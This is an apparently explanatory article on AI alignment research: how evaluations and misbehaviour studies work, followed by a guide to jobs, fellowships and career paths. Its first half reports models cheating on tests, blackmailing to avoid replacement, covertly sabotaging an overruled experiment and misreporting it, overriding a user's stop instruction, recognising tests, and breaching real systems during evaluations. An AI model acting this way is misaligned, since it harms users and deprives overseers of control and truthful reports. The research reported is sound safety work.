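The model's work was the same in every row. The estimates differ so much because the curve is fairly flat and METR has few long tasks to fit it to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are designed to take 16 hours or more. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points puts the horizon at about 13 hours. If changing the treatment of cheating raises the second figure to 75%, the horizon rises to 256 hours, far beyond any task the model attempted.

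None of the rules is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but it can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting every cheat as a success can overstate that ability. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators may influence the cheating they are trying to score.

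### Studying a failure in simulated companies

Researchers who study failures look for behaviour that nobody has described precisely, then try to find out what causes it. In the agentic misalignment study of 2025, Anthropic's fellows tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information on their own. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to harmful acts when they faced replacement or their goals conflicted with the company's. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) later used a version in which a model handling a company's email learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. In the best-known version, the model could blackmail someone. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* puts the highest blackmail rate at 96%, for Claude Opus 4.

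One way to investigate a striking rate like this is to change a detail that shouldn't matter. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a related scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction, and that the name Claude partly reminded it of its training. Because the original test is public, outsiders can run such comparisons too. In *From 8B to Frontier*, independent researchers repeated the scenarios 100 times per condition and added instructions labelled "permissive", "monitored" and "unmonitored".

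Aengus Lynch did the work for a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), as an Anthropic fellow, with co-authors from Anthropic, MATS and the UK AI Security Institute. They devised situations in which an AI agent's failure would plausibly do harm, ran them with Petri, and read the transcripts. In one scenario, an agent working on a fictional research project at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The project leader overrules it, and the run is about to start. In the transcript they describe most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the run so that it would leave the other model unchanged, then reported a routine success. It admitted this only when the leader asked specific questions.

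One transcript can show that a behaviour is possible. To see whether it recurred, the researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and a judge sorted every run. They put covert sabotage in a separate category from cases where the model interfered without permission but told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. The only other covert case, out of 220 runs with the remaining 11 models, came from Kimi K2.6. Open interference was far more common, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it in 13 of its 20 runs. A single "sabotage" category would have made Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 look much more alike than they were.

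The researchers don't present these figures as a ranking, because twenty runs give wide margins of error and they refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might fail just as often in a scenario refined against it. The researchers also checked whether Gemini's behaviour was a reaction to being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs, more than for any other model, its output mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to settle the question, and a model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

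In another scenario, the user was a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from the investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the investors his misleading figure and disguised the payment in the accounts, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it contacted the lawyer and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. A safeguard that only made the model more willing to act against wrongdoing could make this kind of overreach more common.

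### What staged scenarios can predict

Critics have long argued that such scenarios are too contrived or simple to predict how models behave in the real world. Some of the researchers' own results support this criticism. The clean-water experiment suggests that models sometimes act out a story, and Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail is similar. The auditor's writing can also reveal that a scenario is a test. In a sample of messages that Petri's auditor wrote while posing as a user, Anthropic found that the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often as in real conversations with chatbots. Some messages had dates from 2024, which a newer model could recognise as too old for a live conversation.

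Lynch and colleagues accept that their cases are not real incidents and call them "early warning signs". They say they aim to find concrete failures that developers can measure and study before giving agents more authority. They also point to a case outside the laboratory. After a volunteer maintainer of open-source software rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* goes further and treats models' attacks on real targets in 2026 as an answer to the critics.

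Those attacks refute the claim that models only misbehave in fiction, but they don't show that the rates from staged scenarios apply elsewhere. A blackmail rate of 96% applies to one carefully built situation, and the number of blackmail attempts per million ordinary office tasks could be close to zero. Several of the attacks happened during safety tests, so they are also poor evidence about ordinary use. Researchers need data from ordinary use to estimate everyday rates. OpenAI built one such test from de-identified ChatGPT conversations, but it chose conversations that reliably led to deception, so even that test does not give the overall rate.

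Other researchers have tried to narrow the gap by making the tests more realistic. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new version of Petri with 70 more scenarios and better ways to keep models from recognising a test. In March its researchers measured how easily one could tell Petri's transcripts from real ones, and whether giving the auditor material from real deployments made that harder.

### A trait passed on through numbers

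Some failures come from training and would not show up in a simulated office. Another group of Anthropic fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists starts to prefer owls too. The fellows found that misaligned behaviour could spread this way even after they carefully filtered the data. This matters because developers often train new models on text written by older ones.

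Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a similar design. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers and separators, kept 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned the student on them without the instruction about animals. Then they asked the student 50 differently worded questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and sampled 100 answers to each. The untrained student provides the baseline. It named wolves in 8.9% of answers, so a rate of 9% after training would not show that the student had picked up the teacher's preference.

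As another control, the fellows had included a student built from a different base model, and the trait did not transfer to it. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the filter had missed a readable message about owls, because any capable model could have picked it up. The numbers seem to affect only a student whose weights started out like the teacher's.

Nief and colleagues, all at the University of Chicago, then asked whether the effect depended on the method of fine-tuning. To save money, researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze a matrix of weights, *W*, and train two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product they add to it:

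*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

The rank, *r*, is the width of the narrow matrices, and α controls the size of the change. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million weights, but an adapter of rank 8 has only 16,000.

The effect depended heavily on the adapter's rank. One small Qwen model, tested for a liking for wolves, named the animal in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. When they trained the model with its usual system prompt and tested it without one, the 50% fell to 13%. For cats and eagles, they could restore most of the effect by switching the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, so the model had apparently learned to associate its own name with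 the teacher's taste.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Their evidence is strong for the open-weight models they tested, but the claim in their title is broader. Earlier researchers had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. Nief and colleagues also tried higher LoRA ranks, and so found the effect for several animals where the earlier researchers had not. Since many developers use LoRA adapters, a fault that occurs only with adapters could still affect them.

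### Taking a mitigation through its tests

Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers, both Anthropic fellows, tested a possible remedy for the behaviour in the simulated companies, with three Anthropic researchers as co-authors. Developers commonly describe how a model should behave in a document called a model spec or constitution, then fine-tune the model on examples of that behaviour. Li and colleagues thought that examples alone leave too much unspecified, so they added a stage called model spec midtraining between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which they trained the model on many invented documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

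In an initial toy experiment, researchers trained two copies of a small model on different documents about cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed the preferences. When asked about art or transport, the first copy preferred cheaper items. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

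For the more serious test, they needed an untreated baseline, and two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, took harmful actions in 68% and 54% of runs. After midtraining and fine-tuning, the rates were 5% and 7%. Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone reduced them nearly as much. The hardest comparison to pass was with an alternative method, fine-tuning on examples that included the model's written reasoning about the spec, which cut the rates to 48% and 14%. Without this comparison, a reader might credit midtraining with an improvement that any reasonable training would have produced. For Qwen3-32B, the alternative achieved much of the improvement without midtraining, and with enough fine-tuning data it caught up.

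They trained the models on single exchanges with a user but tested them on long tasks with tools, so the treated models couldn't pass just by recognising familiar conversations. In these tasks, the model comes across the temptation on its own and has to accept being replaced if it resists. They repeated the main experiment with four random seeds. One compromise was that they applied the treatment in these tests to models that had already learned to act as assistants. An author explained in the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining* that they wanted to see whether it would work on finished models. In the cheese experiment they had applied it earlier, as the method is designed to be used.

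A mitigation can also prevent bad behavior, such as blackmail, by making a chatbot refuse every request, which leaves it useless. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a check for lost abilities after a related treatment. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on some 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, trained another on a similar number about AIs behaving badly, and gave a third copy no such documents. All three then received the same training in reasoning. Their scores on difficult science questions and programming problems didn't differ significantly. The documents had done no visible harm to these abilities, though such tests wouldn't reveal whether a model had become tiresome or overcautious in conversation.

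The documents did little good either. On multiple-choice questions that resembled them, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In conversations, the copy trained on bad behaviour did about as well as the one trained on good behaviour, and tests with tools showed no clear difference among the three. OpenAI's documents were stories about AIs making good or bad choices, not explanations of a spec, so this doesn't refute Li and colleagues. It does show how much a result can depend on how closely the test resembles the training data.

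Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point at which the method fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and midtrained models either to follow a charter of rules or to save money. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. But when they replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured saving money, the figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, this model still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change.

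They also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, to see whether the model would apply rules it had only read about. One model followed them 53% of the time, against 19% for a control that had read unrelated documents. Another followed them 37% of the time, against 26% for its control. The method helped, but not enough for a developer to rely on it. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in a simple invented setting, and the large companies may have better versions of the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tried it on Gemini 3 Flash and reports in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* that the fine-tuning stage instilled the desired traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

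### Why a better score may mean little

Kutasov and colleagues deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test and related tests, which a careless developer might do by accident. They generated thousands of these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on the transcripts reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, and using better answers, in which the assistant explained its ethical reasons, reduced it to about 3%. But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. A developer who did this by accident would have a better score but much the same model, and the test would no longer reveal the problem.

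They then tried training data that looked nothing like the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data produced the same improvement as about 28 times as much data from the look-alike scenarios, and this time the model also did better in an older version of the audits. Claude Sonnet 4 had the further advantage that its pre-training ended before anyone published the blackmail test, so its pre-training data couldn't have included descriptions of the test. Researchers who use newer models can't be sure of this.

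Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is a real change from the earlier blackmail rate of 96%, but the result becomes less informative each year because the company has had longer to work on the problem. These models include Claude Opus 4.6, which interfered openly in 13 of Lynch and colleagues' 20 runs.

A score can also improve because the model has become better at recognising tests. OpenAI raises this possibility about its own treatment, since a model trained on thousands of documents about AI safety may notice more easily when it is in a safety test. METR has a similar worry about cheating. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because the misbehaviour was obvious enough to catch. If a later model seemed to behave much better, METR would want to know whether it had only learned to avoid detection,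 which METR says ordinary pre-release tests can't settle.

Researchers can protect themselves by withholding some tests from the people who do the training, and by making those tests differ in format as well as wording. They can also try their auditing methods on models with planted faults, because nobody knows how many faults an audit of a real model has missed. For AuditBench, released in March 2026, Anthropic's researchers planted hidden behaviours in 56 models so that others could see which auditing techniques find them.

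### Keeping tests away from real systems

Incidents in 2026 showed that an evaluation can itself do harm. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Understanding AI describes another case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The project's owner noticed the attack and stopped it. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Evaluation work now includes isolating the test, which means that someone has to confirm before a run starts that the model can reach only the systems that belong to the test, and someone has to be able to stop the run.

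### The skills each activity uses

Someone who builds evaluations spends much of her time writing and reading. She has to define a behaviour precisely enough that two people would label a transcript the same way, and notice when an auditor has asked a leading question. She also needs enough statistics to judge a scorer and enough software engineering to run thousands of conversations safely. Tools have reduced the amount of programming. Petri's developers once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. But they found models poor at inventing realistic scenarios, so people had to do that part. Knowledge from another occupation can help with this. Whoever wrote the scenario about the dishonest founder, for example, had to know what a company's closing accounts look like and why a lawyer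 would want to approve the figures.

Studying failures takes more scientific judgement. The researcher has to think of a mundane explanation for a striking transcript and find a comparison that would reveal it, such as a scenario in which the company has done nothing wrong or a student model built from a different base model. Nief and colleagues also needed to know how fine-tuning works inside the model to think of varying the rank.

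Testing mitigations requires the most machine-learning engineering, because the researcher has to create training data, run several stages of training and keep everything but the treatment the same. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used supervised fine-tuning for this so that they could try many versions of a dataset quickly. Data quality mattered a lot. When they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 times as high. In March 2026, two months before that study appeared, Anthropic presented an AI agent that looks for mitigations with little human help, but someone still has to choose the tests that are withheld from the agent.

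## What employers and programmes ask for

Few people are equally good at all of this, so employers divide the work among research engineers, research scientists and research leads. They describe each job in public advertisements, which are much better evidence of what employers say they want than of whom they hire.

### Engineers, scientists and leads

The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job notice that closed in June 2026, separates the two roles most clearly. The hiring team studies how models become harder to test and monitor. Its scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and write them up, so they have to produce convincing research proposals and find flaws in other people's safety claims. Its engineers build the systems that make the experiments possible and fast. They need to write production-quality code and understand what the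 scientists want from it.

In the flattery project, a scientist would notice that the test also needs users who correct real mistakes, and an engineer would run ten thousand conversations overnight without losing any. A research lead would have decided that flattery was worth studying. 80,000 Hours says research leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction. They need strong research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth doing.

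The AI Security Institute treats engineer and scientist as two ends of a spectrum and asks applicants which way they lean. It also combined the two in the job title for its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which was open until the end of September 2026. In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic looks for people who could call themselves both, and the sample projects range from writing scripts that generate test questions to contributing ideas and text to papers. One team at Google DeepMind advertised for a research engineer but told applicants to think of everyone there as a "member of technical staff", strong in research as well as engineering. The nonprofit FAR.AI uses the same title and acknowledges "significant overlap between scientist and engineer roles" in its *Research Scientist* advert.

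METR has gone furthest in combining roles. It merged its applications for engineers, scientists and research stream leads into a single job, *Member of Technical Staff*, which pays between $286,000 and $503,000. An applicant can no longer tell from the title whether she would set a project's direction or follow someone else's. But METR still advertises a specialised job running its evaluations, which it wants to do faster and more reliably.

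The pace of the work probably explains some of this. A researcher who decides each morning what to run that night loses time whenever someone else has to code the idea.

### Degrees, publications and experience

At Google DeepMind the job title still matters, because the company asks engineers and scientists for different qualifications. The engineering posts are *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026). The scientist posts are an ordinary alignment position and a much more senior one, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*.

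OpenAI's roles differ by team. *Researcher, Alignment* is for general alignment research. *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* is for work on whether a model's written-out reasoning reliably warns its overseers of misbehaviour. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is for work on preventing harmful actions by AI agents. The table compares these with the AI Security Institute's two roles and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026). Four of these advertisements are dated June or July 2026, and the others are undated.

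| Job | Degree | Publications | Programming | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, engineer/scientist | Bachelor's or equivalent | An advantage | Significant software, machine-learning or research engineering | Some empirical AI research |
| Google DeepMind, alignment engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent | Not listed | Three years in software, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research | Training large models an advantage |
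| Google DeepMind, mitigations engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent; PhD an advantage | An advantage | Five years in software | Building classifiers at scale an advantage |
| Google DeepMind, alignment scientist | PhD or equivalent | Not listed | Not listed | Alignment research an advantage |
| Google DeepMind, senior scientist | PhD or equivalent | At least one | Not listed | Six years |
| OpenAI, alignment | PhD or equivalent | Not listed | Strong engineering of large systems | Deep understanding of alignment methods |
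| OpenAI, monitorability | Not listed | Not listed | Ease in moving between ideas and code | Hands-on work with large models |
| OpenAI, agent safety | Not listed | Not listed | Excellent technical execution | Proven strength in engineering or applied research |
| AI Security Institute, scientist | Not listed | Papers, blog posts or other public work | Research code | Hands-on research on language models |
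| AI Security Institute, engineer | Not listed | Papers, blog posts or other public work | Production-quality Python | Language models at scale |

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that looks for deception in AI models, also combines the scientist and engineer titles in its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* post. A job-board summary of the post mentions software engineering, analytical skill and experience training language models with reinforcement learning.

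Every employer in the table that lists a doctorate also accepts an "equivalent", but none explains what would count. Four years as a software engineer probably wouldn't satisfy OpenAI's alignment team, which asks for equivalent experience "in research". For scientists, Google DeepMind accepts "equivalent practical experience", which could cover more kinds of work.

Anthropic says that candidates need no formal certifications or education credentials. Its minimum education requirement is a bachelor's degree or "an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience", so a programmer who left university early could qualify if she has done comparable work.

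Employers are most willing to do without experience in safety. OpenAI's agent team welcomes people who have only recently come to think safety is important, and Google DeepMind lists safety research as preferred but not required for its alignment engineers. Few employers are as flexible about machine learning experience. OpenAI's monitorability team wants people who have trained, tested or debugged large models, and the AI Security Institute expects even its engineers to have worked with language models at scale. Some older advice therefore looks optimistic. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for empirical jobs right away without a machine learning background, though it adds that such a background helps. Of the jobs in the table, Google DeepMind's engineering posts come closest to matching this advice, because years of ordinary software development count towards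 the minimum requirements.

Applicants who miss one of the listed criteria may still get an interview, and Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion. Meeting all the criteria does not guarantee an interview.

The pay suggests that these employers compete for some of the same people. OpenAI's three posts start at between $250,000 and $380,000 and go up to $500,000, and Anthropic's range is $350,000 to $500,000. METR, a nonprofit, pays about as much in salary, but the companies add shares. The American version of Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists a lower salary of $174,000 to $253,000, also with shares. The AI Security Institute's bands run from £65,000 to £145,000, and it expected to fill its post on the model-monitoring team at £85,000 to £95,000.

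### From an introductory course to a fellowship

People who can't yet meet these requirements can choose from courses and placements that come progressively closer to a research job. In introductory courses, participants read about the alignment problem and discuss it. The best known is BlueDot's AI alignment course, which 80,000 Hours recommends under an earlier name, AGI Safety Fundamentals. MAIA runs a similar course at MIT.

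ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an engineering course that teaches people to build and train models themselves. The course uses a deep-learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, according to 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours also says the material is probably very challenging without a mentor, and that many people who try to learn alone struggle with the lack of structure. Someone who finishes such a course has working code and can run experiments, but the exercises have known answers.

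In a mentored project, participants work on a question whose answer is unknown. SPAR offers these projects part-time, so people can try research without giving up a job or a degree. Full-time fellowships include LASR Labs, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The table compares MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, using Anthropic's call for applications from January 2026 and the MATS calls for summer and autumn 2026.

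| | Anthropic Fellows | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 12 weeks in summer, 10 in autumn; some fellows continue for 6 to 12 months |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | $5,000 a month in autumn, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Computing budget | About $15,000 a month | $8,000 a month in autumn |
| What a fellow produces | A public output, such as a paper | In summer, a research plan and then a poster |
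| Selection | References, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion | An application of one to two hours, then references, coding tests, work tests or interviews, depending on the mentor |
| Who can take part | People who can already work in the US, the UK or Canada | All nationalities (summer) |

Over four months, an Anthropic fellow receives about $67,000 and can spend about $60,000 on computing. An autumn fellow at MATS receives about $11,500 over ten weeks and can spend about $18,500 on computing. MATS also covers living costs, which narrows the gap in pay. The Anthropic fellow's pay is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, well below the $350,000 starting pay of the company's own alignment researchers. Anthropic fellows also work mainly with open-weight models and public interfaces, so they have much less access to Claude than staff do.

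In January, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of its fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers, though a University of Chicago notice about the programme attributes that figure to a single earlier cohort. Anthropic now says that over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship. The decline may mean little, because fellows can finish a paper months before publishing it and recent cohorts have had less time to publish.

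About 75% of MATS fellows continue into an extension after the first 12 weeks, according to MATS, and the extension accounts for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Continuing depends on mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of the fellow's research plan and poster, so the early weeks are also a second round of selection. Each fellow has a research manager as well as a mentor. The manager checks on progress, helps with stalled projects and can advise on job applications.

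Employers also offer internships that resemble fellowships. In its posting for *Research Engineer Intern (Fall 2026)*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety promises each intern a mentor, use of its computing cluster and a place on a small team that writes a publication. Interns can propose their own experiments but have to defend why they are important.

Few people need to complete every stage. Anthropic requires its fellows to be fluent in Python and available full-time, but doesn't list any of the courses as a requirement. The University of Southern California's engineering school told its students that strong Python was the main technical requirement (USC Viterbi, 2026). 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into the field from other quantitative subjects in under a year, but says others may need several years to prepare.

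### Whether newcomers need a doctorate

Anthropic says applicants for its fellowship don't need a PhD, prior machine-learning experience or published papers, but 80,000 Hours says the vast majority of research leads have a PhD. Both statements can be true because they concern people at different stages. A fellow spends four months on a project that a mentor has helped to choose, while a lead has to find the questions and supervise the people who answer them. 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit of a doctorate is practice at setting and carrying out one's own research agenda, which is close to what a lead does.

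The statements also differ because Anthropic is describing who may apply, while 80,000 Hours is describing who holds a job. An employer that requires no degree might receive 1,000 applications, 200 of them from people with doctorates. If it hired 10% of those 200 and 2% of the other 800, it would take on 20 people with doctorates and 16 without, so more than half of its new staff would have a qualification it never asked for. Someone who saw only the advertisement could not tell whether the employer hired mostly people with doctorates or mostly undergraduates.

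Timing may also help explain why so many leads have doctorates. A doctorate takes four to six years, so many of today's leads must have chosen to do one before MATS began in late 2021, and well before Anthropic took its first fellows in early 2025. People who took a fellowship instead have had little time to become leads. If many of them become leads, the share with doctorates will fall. It may have fallen already, since 80,000 Hours doesn't give a count to support its "vast majority" and parts of its guide describe the field as it was in 2023.

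The guide also says that many technical safety jobs, though definitely not all, will require a PhD. In the table, however, every advertisement that mentions a PhD also accepts an equivalent. Employers may have relaxed their rules since the guide was written, or 80,000 Hours may have counted "PhD or equivalent" as a requirement. In practice it can be one, because applicants without a doctorate have to show several years' worth of research in some other form. Even a short doctorate takes about four years, compared with four months for a fellowship. A MATS fellow who wins the longest extension gets about 15 months, and the AI Security Institute counts that kind of training in favour of applicants for its scientist roles.

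Newcomers don't need a doctorate for fellowships or most engineering jobs. Scientists at Google DeepMind and on OpenAI's alignment team need either a doctorate or something comparable. For leads, 80,000 Hours calls a PhD "practically the default", but adds that contributors can also rise to lead roles, and that the boundary between contributor and lead is increasingly blurry at some large companies.

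### Tests of fit

Some employers have tried to describe the skill they need without mentioning qualifications, and 80,000 Hours quotes two of them. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic said the company would immediately interview anyone who could, within a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one.

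DeepMind's test dates from about 2022. Anthropic's is probably about as old, since 80,000 Hours lists it beside another employer's criteria from 2023. Both tests were thresholds for an interview, with no promise of a job. They were still demanding, since three hundred hours is seven or eight weeks of full-time work, and 80,000 Hours warns that replicating a paper can be quite hard. It suggests asking for feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours on it.

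These tests were useful because the finished work was hard to produce without the skill. To reproduce a paper, a person had to understand an incomplete description, write the training code and find out why the first results were wrong. Today a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, can do much of the programming. Under its usual rule, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours, though the estimate is very uncertain. Reproducing a paper takes far longer, but an applicant can break the work into pieces of about that size.

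A reproduced paper on an applicant's web page is therefore weaker evidence of her programming ability than it was in 2022. It may still be evidence of her judgement if someone questions her about it. She should be able to explain why her figures differ from the published ones and which of the AI agent's mistakes she caught. The AI Security Institute now requires both its scientists and its engineers to be able to direct AI agents and verify the quality of the agents' work.

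Employers' current selection methods depend less on work applicants do unobserved. METR uses some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial typically lasting about two days. Anthropic conducts all interviews for its alignment post in Python and asks applicants to confirm that they understand its rules on using AI. The AI Security Institute may put candidates through six stages, including a technical assessment and a research interview. If applicants use agents for take-home tests, the tests have the same weakness as reproduced papers, but an employer can ask about the work at the next interview.

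Reproducing a paper takes weeks, but applicants with jobs can do it in the evenings. A two-day trial usually requires them to take time off. METR pays for the trial and the travel, subject to visa rules.

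## Routes into the field, shown by individual careers

Some alignment researchers come to the field from doctorates in machine learning or mathematics, others come from software companies, and a few start as undergraduates. Several have published accounts of how they did it, and so have some people who tried for years without success.

### A doctorate in machine learning

Marius Hobbhahn was doing a PhD in machine learning when he applied to several AI safety organisations in late summer 2022. He had read widely about the field, kept hearing that it needed people, and assumed he would find a job easily. He recalls in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* that he reached the final stages at more than one organisation but never received an offer. He thinks the organisations chose correctly, because the people they hired always seemed a clearly better fit.

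That winter he joined MATS under Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. He posted his interpretability work on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Several people have since asked him to apply for a job or help with a project, almost always mentioning one of his posts. By 2023 he was running his own organisation, Apollo Research, and interviewing applicants. In a testimonial for MATS, he says that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. Founders need to know and trust one another, and at MATS Apollo's founders could see each other's research before committing.

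Hobbhahn's doctoral work gave him practice at choosing research questions, but he still needed a public record of safety research, because employers could choose applicants who already had one. He also needed colleagues who wanted to work on the same problem. He had both within about a year. He had planned to do the research even if nobody hired him, using a grant or his own money.

Johannes Treutlein took the same steps in a different order. He joined MATS in the summer of 2022, wrote a paper with Hubinger, and then began a PhD in computer science at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024, so he spent at most about two years on the doctorate before taking the job.

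### Software engineering, with a grant to retrain

Jay Bailey, from Brisbane, had been a software engineer for three and a half years, including 18 months at Amazon, and had never worked in machine learning. In *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*, he says he studied computer science at a university ranked around 1,000th and learned little maths there. He asked for money to retrain from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI safety. He agonised for days over how much to request, then gave the fund three figures: 50%, 75% and 100% of his pay as a contractor. The fund gave him 75%, plus a budget for tutoring and computing.

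He planned to study for 25 hours a week and managed about 20. He had expected to need a full course in linear algebra before using PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, but found he could learn the maths alongside the programming. He began by reproducing reinforcement-learning algorithms, then switched to transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, because he saw the field moving that way. Five months into the grant, MATS invited him to Berkeley for two months of research under Owain Evans. At least three people in his cohort were PhD students from top-20 universities.

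Bailey spent much of the following year "flailing around", as he puts it in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. His first alignment result, which took a day or two, was that GPT-3 became better at deceiving people when he and another fellow prompted it to reason step by step. Evans asked them not to publish this in case it helped others make models more capable, so it couldn't bring Bailey to an employer's attention. He also spent much of his time at MATS trying to improve his maths, which he now thinks was a mistake for someone whose strength was engineering.

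He then tried interpretability, and applied to MATS again to work under Neel Nanda. During the two-week trial, his partner was in a different time zone and always a day ahead of him. They stopped working together, and Bailey gave up a few days later, while his partner was accepted. By then Bailey had accepted six months' funding for another interpretability project, with Joseph Bloom. They eventually agreed that Bloom would do the research and pass Bailey the engineering tasks he hadn't got round to.

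Bailey justifies this arrangement with rough numbers. Suppose Bloom is five times as productive as Bailey at research and twice as productive at engineering. An hour of Bailey's engineering saves Bloom half an hour, in which Bloom can do as much research as Bailey could in two and a half hours. The project gains even though Bloom is better at both jobs.

In late 2023 Bailey applied for jobs in evaluation. Apollo Research rejected him late in its process, but the British government's AI task force, which later became the AI Security Institute, hired him about a year and a half after his grant began.

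Engineers can be useful before they know how to choose a research question. BlueDot's *I'm an experienced SWE* gives the example of taking an experiment that works on 1,000 cases and making it run efficiently on millions. Bailey could contribute in this way from the start, but he had to learn machine learning and try different kinds of research to find out which suited him.

### Mathematics, statistics and biology

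The Timaeus research lead who keeps a detailed log has a doctorate in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. He then worked as an engineer at start-ups for a couple of years and did the AI Futures Fellowship. He found his job at Timaeus on LessWrong. He couldn't show anyone his start-up code because it belonged to his employers, but he had a personal website. Someone later told him that one of its blog posts had been fairly influential in his hiring.

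He already had experience in research and engineering. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, he writes that he had no idea who was working on what, or why, and knew no one he could ask. He thinks he once applied for career coaching and was rejected. He felt "stressed, confused, and lonely" for months.

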